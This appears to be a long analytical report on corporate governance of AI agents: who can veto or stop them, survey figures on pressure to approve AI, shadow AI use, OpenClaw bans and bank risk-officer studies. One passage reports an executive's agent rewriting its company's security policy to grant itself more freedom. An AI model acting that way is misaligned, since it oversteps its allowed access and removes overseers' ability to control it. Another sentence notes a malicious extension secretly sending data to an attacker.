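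Only 13% of ISACA's respondents would hold the CISO ultimately responsible for harm. Splunk's figure is much higher, at 96%, probably because it counted everyone with a share of the work. Many CISOs have a seat on a committee that vets proposed uses of AI, and they could reasonably answer yes on that basis alone. ISACA asked who was ultimately responsible, and most respondents who had an opinion named the technology chief or someone above the CISO. Many CISOs may therefore do much of the work of governing AI without making the final decisions.

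In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. This concern could make a CISO refuse more agents. It could also make the CISO insist that someone else sign a risk acceptance, and stop objecting once they do, which would protect the CISO but not the company.

Other executives fear for their jobs too. In a survey of 900 chief executives for the AI software company Dataiku, 81% of those in the US thought a fellow executive would probably be removed over a failed AI initiative or an AI-related crisis, according to Fair Play Talks. CIO Dive (2026) reports that 61% of executives in a survey by Writer, another AI company, feared losing their job if they failed to lead their organization through the AI transition. An executive could fail by approving an agent that leaks customer data, or by refusing so many agents that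 a competitor gets ahead. These two risks would push a person with a veto in opposite directions, and neither figure separates them.

### Who can stop an agent that is running

In ISACA's survey, 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour in a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% didn't know. Among those who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. Many of those who didn't know are auditors or privacy specialists, who wouldn't be called to shut down a system, so their answers don't necessarily mean their organizations would be slow to do it.

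The respondents who believed they could stop a system within an hour may be too confident. Only 12% of all respondents reported a documented and regularly tested shutdown process, so at least 20% believed they could stop a system that quickly without one. It is harder to excuse that 39% didn't know whether their organization had a documented process at all, because an auditor should know whether one exists, even without knowing how to carry it out.

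Writing for ISACA, Tamim Ahmed argues that an organization should be able to say quickly who can halt a process that uses AI, under what conditions and how fast. The published results mostly cover speed. The retailer's on-call engineer could truthfully have answered "within an hour" while doubting she was allowed to stop the agent.

Organizations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year. Of these, 17%, or about nine per organization, were of high severity and took more than four hours to contain, although a few very large companies could account for much of the average. These containment times are consistent with the third of ISACA's respondents who expect to halt a system within an hour, because containing an incident usually involves finding out what the agent changed and undoing it, which takes much longer than switching it off.

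In a survey by the security company Trend Micro, about 40% of organizations supported a "kill switch" for AI systems and nearly half were unsure. Some of the unsure may not have known what the phrase meant. Others may run AI systems that their business depends on and wonder who would be allowed to shut them down.

A person who approves an agent's actions can block them one at a time, which is a smaller power than vetoing its deployment. In ISACA's poll, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before the system carries them out, and 26% said humans review selected actions or patterns afterwards. At 11% of organizations, people step in only when something alerts them to a problem. 20% of respondents didn't know how the oversight worked. The 36% figure probably overstates human control, because it would include employees who approve refunds without really reading them.

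### Pressure to say yes

The most quoted figure on pressure comes from Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), which reports that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. TrendAI, the company's AI security business, commissioned the survey from Sapio Research (TrendAI, *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise*, 2026). The survey covered 23 countries (Lagonsin, *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks*, 2026), and Trend Micro published the results on March 25.

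Oddly, this figure is slightly encouraging about formal authority. There is little reason to press someone for an approval that nobody needs, so many of these people can probably at least withhold a signature. The figure doesn't show how many gave in.

Trend Micro adds that one in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden, to keep pace with competitors and demand inside the company. That is about 530 people if it means one in seven of everybody surveyed, or about 350 if it means one in seven of those who felt pressured. It is unclear how many of them objected and were overruled. Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* describes the same people as having "still moved forward", which sounds more like decision-makers who overrode their own doubts. The published figure appears to combine people who used their authority, such as a head of customer service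 who approves an agent despite her worries, with people who lost a veto, such as a CISO who refuses an agent that is then deployed anyway.

Almost all CISOs in another survey reported pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues when business deadlines were at stake. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,350 CISOs, application security managers and developers in 14 countries. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey between March 10 and 30 for Checkmarx, which sells tools that look for flaws in software. In a later summary, Checkmarx's *Just Launched*, 47% of CISOs say they feel this pressure frequently.

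The 47% figure is more useful, because almost any CISO with a few years' experience will remember at least one awkward conversation before a deadline. Both figures concern findings about software flaws, not agents. But holding back findings would work just as well with an agent. If someone persuades the retailer's CISO to delay a critical report until after the launch, the agent goes live without anyone having to overrule the CISO.

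Checkmarx also reports that 75% of organizations knowingly deploy vulnerable code at some point, down from 81% a year earlier. This is less alarming than it sounds, because large programs nearly always contain known flaws, many of them trivial, and a company that fixed every one before each release would release very little. The figure would be better evidence about vetoes if it counted only flaws that a security manager had asked someone to fix before release.

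Much of the pressure comes from the top. Most of the technology executives IBM surveyed were under orders from their chief executive, but only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy in the next year. In EY's poll, 85% said their company puts speed to market first and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology develops, while the other 15% said it puts exhaustive vetting before launch first. The poll offered only these two extremes, so some of the 85% might have preferred something in the middle. Still, of the 50% whose governance leaders can halt projects, many must be at companies whose stated priority is to launch.

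### How the answers change with the job

Checkmarx asked CISOs, application security managers and developers some of the same questions. The application security managers, who rank below CISOs and check the developers' software, gave noticeably more pessimistic answers than either of the other groups.

| | CISOs | Application security managers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach in the past year | 11% | 1% | 8% |
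| AI coding is "standardized and governed" | 27–28% | 12% | 27–28% |

The managers see the flaws every day, which may make them better informed but also more pessimistic. A CISO who says that AI coding is governed could be thinking of the policy they signed, while the manager is thinking of the people who ignore it. Answers about whether the security team can block an agent could easily differ in the same way, if CISOs have the rule in mind and managers are thinking of recent exceptions to it.

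Checkmarx's survey results don't fully support its conclusion that the people responsible for security can't agree on what is happening inside their own organizations. The survey compares groups of people across 14 countries, and the CISOs and managers may have given different answers because they work at different companies. Perhaps companies with enough security problems to need several application security managers have more breaches.

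Trend Micro's survey found less of a difference by job, at least in the Philippines. Among its 200 respondents there, 72% of business leaders and 67% of IT leaders had felt pressured to approve AI projects despite their concerns, according to Daily Tribune. With so few respondents, the five-point gap may be due to chance. But it is interesting that business leaders feel pressure at all, since they are usually described as applying it while technical staff resist. A head of customer service, for example, might not feel in charge if her chief executive wants an agent by spring.

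CIOs were more likely than the other leaders Verdantix interviewed to say that the money for AI comes out of the IT budget. They may be right, since they own those budgets, or they may not notice what marketing spends on AI separately. Disagreement about who pays for an agent can lead to a dispute over who may veto it.

IBM surveyed only technology executives, so the complaint that business units bypass IT reflects only one side. The business units might have replied that IT takes too long. A low-risk prototype at FinCo had to wait six months, which makes it hard to blame everyone who went around the committee. In some companies where a CIO reports losing a veto, managers would say that bypassing IT was the only way to get anything done.

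### How often anyone says no

A few surveys come close to counting refusals. The security company Apono commissioned a survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals in December 2025, at organizations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. SecurityBrief US reports that 98% said security and data concerns had already slowed agent projects, narrowed them or added a review. Unlike most of the surveys, this one was explicitly about agents. But the 98% figure combines added reviews with much larger effects, such as a sharply reduced project, and outright refusal isn't among the effects listed. Because nearly everyone gave the same answer, the result also can't help distinguish companies with strong security teams from those with weak ones.

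IBM reports elsewhere that security concerns have led companies to cancel, delay or never expand over a quarter of their AI initiatives. Some of those cancellations were surely vetoes, but the figure could also include projects that a business unit dropped after a bad trial or that are still waiting for a supplier to fix something. Some of the delayed agents may be running by now. The figure would be evidence of vetoes only if it were limited to projects that someone wanted to continue and someone else stopped.

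The plainest evidence that refusals happen comes from Checkmarx's survey, in which 33% of developers named blocked releases among the consequences they face when they fail to fix security flaws. Somebody at those companies can evidently hold back software that other people want to ship. How often this happens is unclear, and a company that blocks a release over a coding flaw may have no process for an agent that a sales manager set up in an afternoon.

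These percentages can't be combined into a rate of successful vetoes, because they count different things at different companies. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many agents were refused and how many of those were deployed anyway. Suppose the retailer's staff proposed 200 agents last year, the CISO refused 12, and five of those went live anyway. The CISO would be using the veto, but it would be failing about 40% of the time. It would also help to know how many agents never reached the CISO, since even a veto that always held would mean less if staff had quietly deployed another 300 agents.

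### Who pays for the surveys

Almost everyone who paid for these surveys would benefit if readers concluded that companies have too little control over AI. HiddenLayer, Trend Micro, Checkmarx, Splunk and Apono sell security products, and IBM sells tools for governing AI. EY advises companies on these problems. ISACA sells training and certificates, and announced its results alongside three new credentials in AI auditing, security and risk management.

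A sponsor can influence a survey's result without inventing any answers, just by choosing what to ask. Trend Micro and Checkmarx report how many people felt pressure to approve something or keep quiet. None of the sponsors' published findings covers pressure to refuse a good agent, or how many useful projects a nervous security team stopped. As in the earlier invented example, a real security chief might often turn down an agent that was worth the risk, and these surveys would count that, if at all, as security working well.

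Some of the published figures also appear inconsistent. HiddenLayer's press release describes a survey of 250 leaders, but the web page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to research from "500+ security professionals". The release also calls 31% of organizations "over a third". IBM expects the average number of agents per company to grow by 38% by 2027, to 1,661, yet its growth figures for individual regions all fall between 60% and 87%. Both could be correct if IBM averaged companies in two different ways, but either figure alone would give readers the wrong impression of its precision.

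The people who answer these surveys may not be representative. EY gives a margin of error of four percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of 500 people, but that margin doesn't account for any differences between people who agree to answer a survey about AI governance and those who don't. EY's respondents all work at large technology companies, and IBM's mostly at large organizations, so neither survey can describe a 40-person business that uses a chatbot. The consulting firm Deloitte found that 49% of organizations in its 2026 survey had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. If that share is roughly typical, surveys of CISOs leave out about half of all organizations, including the ones where a security veto is least likely to exist.

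The surveys are still somewhat useful because different polling firms, working for competing sponsors, keep finding that people feel pressed to approve AI and that companies haven't settled who is responsible for it. Both findings are probably true of many large companies, though the exact percentages are unreliable. Some results are more believable because they go against the sponsor's interest. For example, Splunk reported that 6% of CISOs were using AI agents for security, and it would presumably have preferred a higher figure. IBM warns that the relationships in its study don't prove cause and effect, so its finding of fewer incidents at companies with built-in controls doesn't prove that the controls prevented incidents.

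IBM may also have some of the missing evidence already. It gave each company a single score for how well it governs its agents, based on seven features, including who owns an agent, whether someone can override it, and whether anyone assesses the risk before deployment. Publishing the answers on overrides and risk assessment separately, by company size and industry, would reveal more about who can refuse an agent than asking another question about pressure.

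A better survey would separately interview a CISO and a business unit head at the same company about the last agent either wanted to stop. It would ask who objected, who made the final decision, and whether the agent is running today. People tend to be vague about their authority, but they usually remember a specific decision that went against them. Any difference between the two people's answers about who had the final say would also be a finding.

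## Agents and tools that run without approval

Employees were adopting technology without the IT department's approval long before AI agents existed. Researchers call this technology shadow IT. It includes things like a personal file-sharing account and a database the sales team built for itself.

Staff often run unapproved tools because they can't see how to follow the rules and still finish their work. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Some who broke its security rules cared about security and devised their own protections to replace the official ones. An employee who deletes the names from a customer's complaint before pasting it into a forbidden chatbot is doing much the same. She has reduced the risk, but the CISO doesn't know about the chatbot or the precaution.

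Tightening control doesn't necessarily end shadow IT. *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2017) describes a mid-sized savings bank whose business units relied on their own systems because they had a distant relationship with central IT and were short of time and money. When people began to see those systems as risky, power moved back towards central IT, which closed some of them or took them over. According to the paper, a formal risk program may not stop the cycle from repeating if the units still have their original reasons for using their own systems. FinCo's frustrated teams likewise went back to unapproved AI tools.

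A company can also relax control and let departments run their own technology openly. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), who reviewed the research, call this "business-managed IT" to distinguish it from shadow IT, which is hidden. The security team can then at least see the technology it might later need to stop. But none of these studies tightened the rules in some departments and relaxed them in others to compare the results, so they can't show how much shadow IT a strict veto creates.

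### What employees and managers say

Survey estimates of unapproved AI use vary widely. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher of medical information, found that 17% of about 500 healthcare workers admitted using unauthorized AI tools. In UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*, 81% of employees did. The gap may be partly because hospitals are stricter than other employers, but the wording of the questions matters too. Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained* cites a healthcare survey, possibly the same one, in which 57% had "encountered or used" such tools, which would include people who had only seen a colleague use them.

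*AI Agents at Work 2026* is based on a March 2026 survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. A research firm ran the survey for Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security, and 24% did so regularly. The 24% figure is a better measure of habit, because the 52% includes people who tried a chatbot once. All the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so both figures would probably be lower among staff in general.

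Only 6% of the people using unapproved tools said they hadn't known they needed approval. Four in five said their own accounts were easier to use, 78% said their team considered using unapproved tools normal, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. So even if a company sped up its approvals, employees who already have a tool they like might keep using it.

90% of the executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organization used. Both groups could be right at some companies, but at a typical one the workers' answers are probably more reliable, since workers know what they did.

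The security company BlackFog reports a similar level of use. In its survey of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff, 49% used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved. According to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines, though some of them may never have acted on that opinion.

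More important for agents, 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) describes these as connections by unapproved tools, but if the percentages have the same base, some of the 51% must have connected approved tools, because only 49% use unapproved tools at all. The retailer might approve a chatbot for drafting emails, for example, and an employee might then link it to the customer database, making it much more powerful than the system the retailer approved.

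Managers' estimates may also miss projects that staff hide from them. The EY respondents who put the share of departmental AI projects without formal approval at 52% were directors and executives. State of AI, a set of briefings for mid-sized companies, treats that figure as a minimum for companies other than large technology companies, which have more people working on governance. But large technology companies also have more people who can build an AI tool quickly, so the figure could be too high for other companies. In EY's poll, 70% said their company handles AI approvals through a central team, so many departments evidently had somewhere to ask for approval and didn't get it.

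The software company Ivanti surveyed 3,900 employees in six countries about who owns AI agents. According to The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use*, 85% of IT professionals said that every agent had a named owner, but only 42% said ownership was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% of them reported a named owner for every agent but did not say ownership was clear. The owner may have changed jobs, or may never have learned that owning an agent includes switching it off. The answers also cover only the agents that IT staff know about.

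### What technical records show

Network records can measure AI use without relying on people to report it honestly. Netskope, which can see its customers' traffic, found that 47% of people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, either exclusively or alongside company ones, ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports. Akamai, which runs internet infrastructure, found that 47% of companies' AI conversations went through personal identities. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations.

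A personal account is also an imperfect sign of missing approval. Some employers allow personal accounts, and an employee can misuse a company one.

Counting tools gives a worse picture. The security company Reco found that organizations had authorized 79% of their ordinary online software, while 80% of their AI tools were ungoverned, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. But this method counts a browser extension that one person installed the same as an assistant that 10,000 people use daily. The comparison with ordinary software is more informative because both numbers have this problem. It suggests that companies learned to control most of the older kind of shadow IT, or at least to approve it afterwards.

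Records of agents are much scarcer. Netskope reported in August 2025 that in 5.5% of organizations, users had built agents with popular programming kits and were running them on the organization's own machines, according to Shadow AI Watch. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Netskope's figure is more than a year old and leaves out agents inside a supplier's software, so the true share is surely higher by now. The 82% covers more kinds of agent, but a company with one forgotten agent counts the same as a company with hundreds.

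### The 14.4% figure

The most repeated statistic on this subject, as Shadow AI Watch words it, is that only 14.4% of AI agents went live with full security and IT approval. It comes from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs. Gravitee drew on one survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles and another of 750 technology executives in the United States and Britain.

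Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, explains that the figure is a share of organizations, not of agents: 85.6% of organizations had at least one agent without full approval, and at the other 14.4% every agent had it. The article's title and opening misstate this, but the later correction is believable, partly because Dumbris is promoting a product for approving agents' connections and the more alarming version would sell it better.

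The share of companies that approve all their agents can differ greatly from the share of agents that are approved. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) reports an average of 36.9 agents per company in Gravitee's survey. If 1,000 companies had 37 agents each, and 856 of them each let one agent skip approval, only 14.4% of the companies would have approved every agent, but about 98% of the agents would have approval. If those 856 companies had approved none of their agents, only 14.4% of the agents would have approval. The survey answer is consistent with both cases.

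It isn't necessarily bad if few companies report that all their agents had full approval. A company might have to report that some of its agents lacked full approval because it deliberately lets staff deploy harmless ones without a review, as one heavily regulated organization does for low-risk projects.

Sources also report other Gravitee figures differently. Dumbris writes that 25.5% of organizations have agents that can create other agents, while Shadow AI Watch writes that 25.5% of agents can do this. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reports that companies monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents, while Shadow AI Watch gives 47% as the share that companies don't monitor or secure. The total of three million agents in the two countries is extrapolated by multiplying the average of 36.9 agents per business by government estimates of the number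 of larger businesses.

*Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a newer Gravitee survey, from June 2026, puts the total at 7.2 million agents, 2.4 million of them fully autonomous. Gravitee defines fully autonomous agents as those that act without approval. This refers to approval of each action, so a CISO could have formally approved all 2.4 million agents.

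### The 89% figure

Another popular statistic is that unauthorized AI use falls by 89% when an employer offers approved tools. Vectra AI states this as a general rule, crediting the news site Healthcare Brew, but elsewhere on the same page describes it as the result at one healthcare system. TechRadar's opinion article *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* also attributes the figure to one healthcare system, which had replaced a ban on AI with approved tools.

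Neither account names the healthcare system, explains how it measured unauthorized use, or mentions a comparison with hospitals that kept their bans. The fall in unauthorized use may well be real, but one success can't support a rule for every organization, and an organization where the policy failed would have had little reason to publicize the failure.

Netskope's records are a better test because they cover many organizations. The company's *Threat Labs Report Healthcare 2026* found that use of personal AI applications in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year. Over the same period, use of organization-managed tools rose from 12% to 56%, and the share of people switching between personal and managed accounts rose from 5% to 10%, according to TechTarget.

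The three shares add up to 99% for the first year and 98% for the second, so they probably describe people who used only personal accounts, only managed ones, or both. If so, the share using a personal account at all fell from 87% to 42%. Another Netskope report, covered by IT Brief, supports this, with 43% of healthcare workers still using personal accounts.

A drop of half is impressive, though well short of 89%. The approved tools may not explain the whole drop, because some of these organizations may have blocked personal tools at the same time. Netskope also wouldn't normally see a nurse using a chatbot on her own phone.

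### Bans on OpenClaw

Many companies had to decide quickly whether to allow OpenClaw, an agent that staff could install themselves. It can read email, open files and run programs with the permissions of whoever installed it. According to TechRadar, Cisco's researchers tested the top-ranked extension in OpenClaw's public collection and found that it secretly sent data to an attacker. The security company Kaspersky found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. China banned OpenClaw from government systems.

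Several technology companies restricted OpenClaw within weeks. Wired reported in February 2026 that an executive at Meta had told staff to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad, who runs the startup Massive, told its 20 or so employees to keep it away from company hardware and work accounts. The president of the software company Valere banned it after an employee mentioned it in a chat channel. A week later, Valere's chief executive let a research team test it on an old computer.

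Senior people issued these vetoes within days, without waiting for a committee. But a threat of dismissal works only if somebody finds the agent. Another chief executive told Wired that his company allows only about 15 programs on its devices and should automatically block anything else. This policy had in effect banned OpenClaw before anyone wrote it, and it didn't rely on employees reading a warning.

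Valere's exception also seems wise, because it kept the agent away from clients' data and gave curious staff a legitimate way to try it. Samsung took longer to reach a similar compromise. Its engineers pasted confidential code and meeting notes into ChatGPT in 2023, and the company banned the chatbot, then changed course and developed its own AI tool, according to Vectra AI.

### Does a strict veto drive use out of sight?

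Many security companies argue that bans backfire. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives, warns that blocking a tool "drives usage further underground", but gives no data on whether it does. Blocking was still the executives' most common response to finding shadow AI: 35% blocked the tool, while 29% brought it under control and let people keep using it.

The usual evidence on bans is a finding by the software company Software AG, cited by TechRadar, that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. More than half did not say they would. Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved tool, a retailer bans it, and 46 continue in secret. The ban reduces total harm as long as each hidden user does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as before. Hidden use might be that much worse if employees are afraid to report leaks. The calculation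 leaves out any useful work the other 54 did with the tool.

A survey by the software company PagerDuty found that two in three office professionals had used AI at work knowing that company policy didn't permit it, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*. Udinmwen reports in *Intentionally hide using AI* that 48% of those caught faced formal discipline. The survey doesn't measure how many people would have used the tools without a ban.

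Okta's own results are slight evidence against strict controls being the main cause of shadow AI. Among companies that had only begun to discover their AI use and had no formal controls, 25% reported extensive shadow AI, against 13% overall. But companies with good controls may have less shadow AI because they also provide better approved tools, and these figures are security executives' own estimates of something they can't fully see.

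Defenders of a veto can also reply that blocking works even when persuasion fails. An anonymous Australian healthcare organization blocked unapproved AI tools and directed staff to Microsoft's Copilot. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* reports that prompts sent to outside tools fell from 446 to 32 in 30 days. Aona sold the organization the blocking software, a browser extension. Its count would have fallen just as far if staff had moved to their phones, so it is hard to tell whether they stopped using outside tools or used them where Aona couldn't detect it.

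A veto is easier to enforce against agents than against chatbots. An employee can copy a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her phone, and a block on the company's network won't stop her. But an unapproved agent can't issue refunds without an account on the payment system, so refusing credentials limits what it can do even if the company never discovers it.

An agent can get around this protection by using a person's login, and 16% of the workers in Okta's survey had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that an agent running someone's web browser "looks indistinguishable" from that person, according to The Executive Brief. A company can make it harder for agents to use employees' logins by requiring a physical security key for each payment session. It can also stop employees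 from connecting outside tools to their work accounts without an administrator's consent, which would have prevented many of the connections in BlackFog's survey.

Network blocks also miss agents that staff create inside software the company has approved. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told CSO Online that unaccounted-for agents often emerge through approved low-code and no-code tools. Jain concludes that approving agents beforehand is no longer enough and that continuous oversight should take priority. A company could switch off the agent-building feature, or limit which data those agents can reach, without banning the whole product.

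Few companies seem to use automatic blocks even on agents they know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 11% automatically block an action that exceeds an agent's permitted scope, while 38% ask a person to approve it and 24% require only a record of it.

Thomson Reuters recommends combining network controls and lists of permitted programs with approved tools that meet employees' needs. This recommendation fits the evidence best, although the healthcare examples can't separate the effect of blocking outside tools from the effect of providing approved ones. A hospital group could test the effect of blocking by introducing the approved tool everywhere, blocking outside tools at only half of its sites, and then asking staff anonymously whether they use outside tools on their phones.

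### When senior staff go around the process

The surveys suggest that senior people are at least as likely as junior staff to bypass the rules, though managers often attribute shadow AI to junior employees' impatience. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by the news site Cybernews. The table lists its results alongside those from Ivanti, BlackFog and UpGuard.

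| Survey | Behavior or attitude | Senior or specialist group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | Uses unapproved AI tools | 93% of executives and senior managers | 59% of employees |
| Ivanti | Hides AI use | 42% of leaders | 23% of other employees |
| BlackFog | Puts speed before privacy or security | 69% of presidents and top executives | 37% of administrative staff |
| UpGuard | Uses unapproved AI tools | 88% of security leaders | 81% of employees |

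Leaders can hide AI use without evading a veto. Just over half of those who hid theirs told Ivanti they wanted a "secret advantage", so some may have been using an approved tool and hiding it from rivals for promotion. Executives may also admit more in surveys because they have less to fear. But surveys from four sponsors found a gap in the same direction, though UpGuard's is small.

Suppose the retailer's chief executive connects a personal agent to her work email. The administrator who could cut off its access ranks several levels below her and has probably never refused her a request. The CISO could object, but only to the chief executive or the board. Both employees have the formal authority to refuse an unapproved agent, but in practice they can use it only when the agent's owner is junior enough.

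Her example also makes the veto harder to enforce on everyone else. Most of Okta's respondents who used unapproved AI said their team considered the practice normal, and 21% of BlackFog's respondents believed their employer would ignore it if the work got done on time. An employee who has seen the chief executive's agent answer an email has good reason to believe the same. Security leaders who use unapproved tools themselves, as most in UpGuard's survey did, will also find it awkward to discipline others for it.

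The chief executive may have the authority to accept the risk of her agent, and she might say this means the agent is approved. But if she never records a risk acceptance, nobody will check what the agent can reach or think to remove it when she leaves.

Senior people's agents can also do more, because their owners have access to more. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told a 2026 conference that an agent belonging to the head of one of America's 50 largest companies had rewritten the company's security policy to give itself more freedom. Every credential check had passed, and the company noticed the change only by accident, according to The Executive Brief. Kurtz's company sells security software, and the account doesn't name the other company, but the story shows the limit of relying on credentials, which establish what someone is allowed to do. A chief executive may be allowed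 to do almost anything. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the security policy would probably have stopped the agent, whoever owned it.

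## Studies of whether gatekeepers reduce failures

Even a veto that nobody can bypass is of little use if its holder blocks the wrong things. Researchers have tested whether approvers prevent failures at banks and in software teams, but apparently not yet for AI agents. The findings seem to conflict, since banks with powerful risk officers had smaller extreme losses, while software teams that need permission from an outside board work more slowly and fail about as often as other teams.

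### Risk officers at large American banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 of the 100 largest US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how much standing each bank gave its risk managers.

Four of the index's six parts cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has experience in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average. A statistical method called principal component analysis combines the six into a single score, giving most weight to the parts that tend to vary together, so the researchers did not have to set the weights themselves.

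The researchers measured extreme losses, or "tail risk", as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower, which would reduce the average tail risk from 4.7% to 4.1%. Without adjusting for fixed differences between banks, the effect was smaller, at about 5%. Banks that scored high before the 2007–2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They did not clearly hold fewer risky mortgage securities once the researchers properly adjusted for size, so it isn't clear which risks their risk officers avoided.

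A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a strong risk officer, without the officer making any difference. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in culture, and banks still took fewer risks when their risk officers were stronger. Causation could also run the other way, if heavy losses led banks to strengthen their risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hurt most by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not afterwards strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did. This is evidence against banks learning from losses, but it is consistent with some banks being persistently careless.

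A bank's appetite for risk can also change, so the researchers looked for something that would affect a bank's index without reflecting its own appetite. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, reasoning that banks tend to follow their peers. The part of each bank's index predicted by this average was still associated with lower tail risk. The index was also associated with lower tail risk in a further test that accounted for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years. The researchers conclude that changes in appetite cannot explain the entire relationship. Banks of similar size may also have changed their business in similar ways, which would weaken the test based on peers.

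The index measures standing but doesn't record whether a risk officer ever refused anything. When the researchers replaced it with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board committee's quality, neither was significantly related to changes in tail risk within a bank. The results therefore don't show which features of the safer banks another bank should copy.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom the risk officer reports to, which is closer to the question of a veto. They compared reporting lines at US banks in 2006 with share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Shares in the 85 mostly large banks with enough information lost an average of 26%. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk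 officer reported to the board than at other banks, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

These effects are very large, but they come from only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result. The researchers measured the reporting lines before the crisis, which makes reverse causation less likely, but they found no valid way to rule out that some other quality of those banks explained both the reporting lines and the results.

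In the same study, putting the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Having a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. It had to meet an estimated six or seven times a year to make up the difference, and the average committee met about four times.

### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. The law created something like an experiment because it forced some banks to add these gatekeepers.

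CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarizes a study that used data from 2005 to 2018. The researchers compared banks that had to change their risk oversight under Dodd-Frank with banks that the law covered but that already complied. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, mostly measuring share price volatility but also outcomes such as tail risk and bad loans. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%.

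This is better evidence about cause than either of the earlier studies. But it covers reluctant banks, which can satisfy the law by appointing a risk officer their traders ignore. Ellul and Yerramilli had also suggested that banks might appoint risk managers to please supervisors and give them no real power. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion line to test the risk officer requirement that way. An earlier version of the paper, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues' *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. If the law's other provisions made every bank safer, a new risk officer had less risk left to reduce.

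Together, the three studies suggest that creating the post does little to reduce failures, but that giving its holder standing in the company might help. A law that made every company appoint an AI risk officer would probably also do little.

### A second person on the mortgage

The best evidence on an actual veto comes from one European bank. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analyzed 76,372 mortgage applications that the bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for lending more, but it paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

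The bank's software gave each application a rating and calculated the ratio of the loan to the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer applications alone. The riskier ones, 11% of the total, went to a risk manager who could refuse them. The risk manager never spoke to the borrower but saw all the documents, could question the loan officer, and usually decided within a day or two.

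In May 2009 the bank began to require this approval for more kinds of loan. Defaults on the newly covered kinds then fell by more than half relative to the others. Berg also compared loans on either side of the new cutoff. Among loans for 90% to 100% of a property's value, those with a rating of 5 needed no approval, and 4.4% of them defaulted within two years. Those with the slightly worse rating of 6 needed approval, and 2.5% defaulted, apparently fewer because a second person had checked them.

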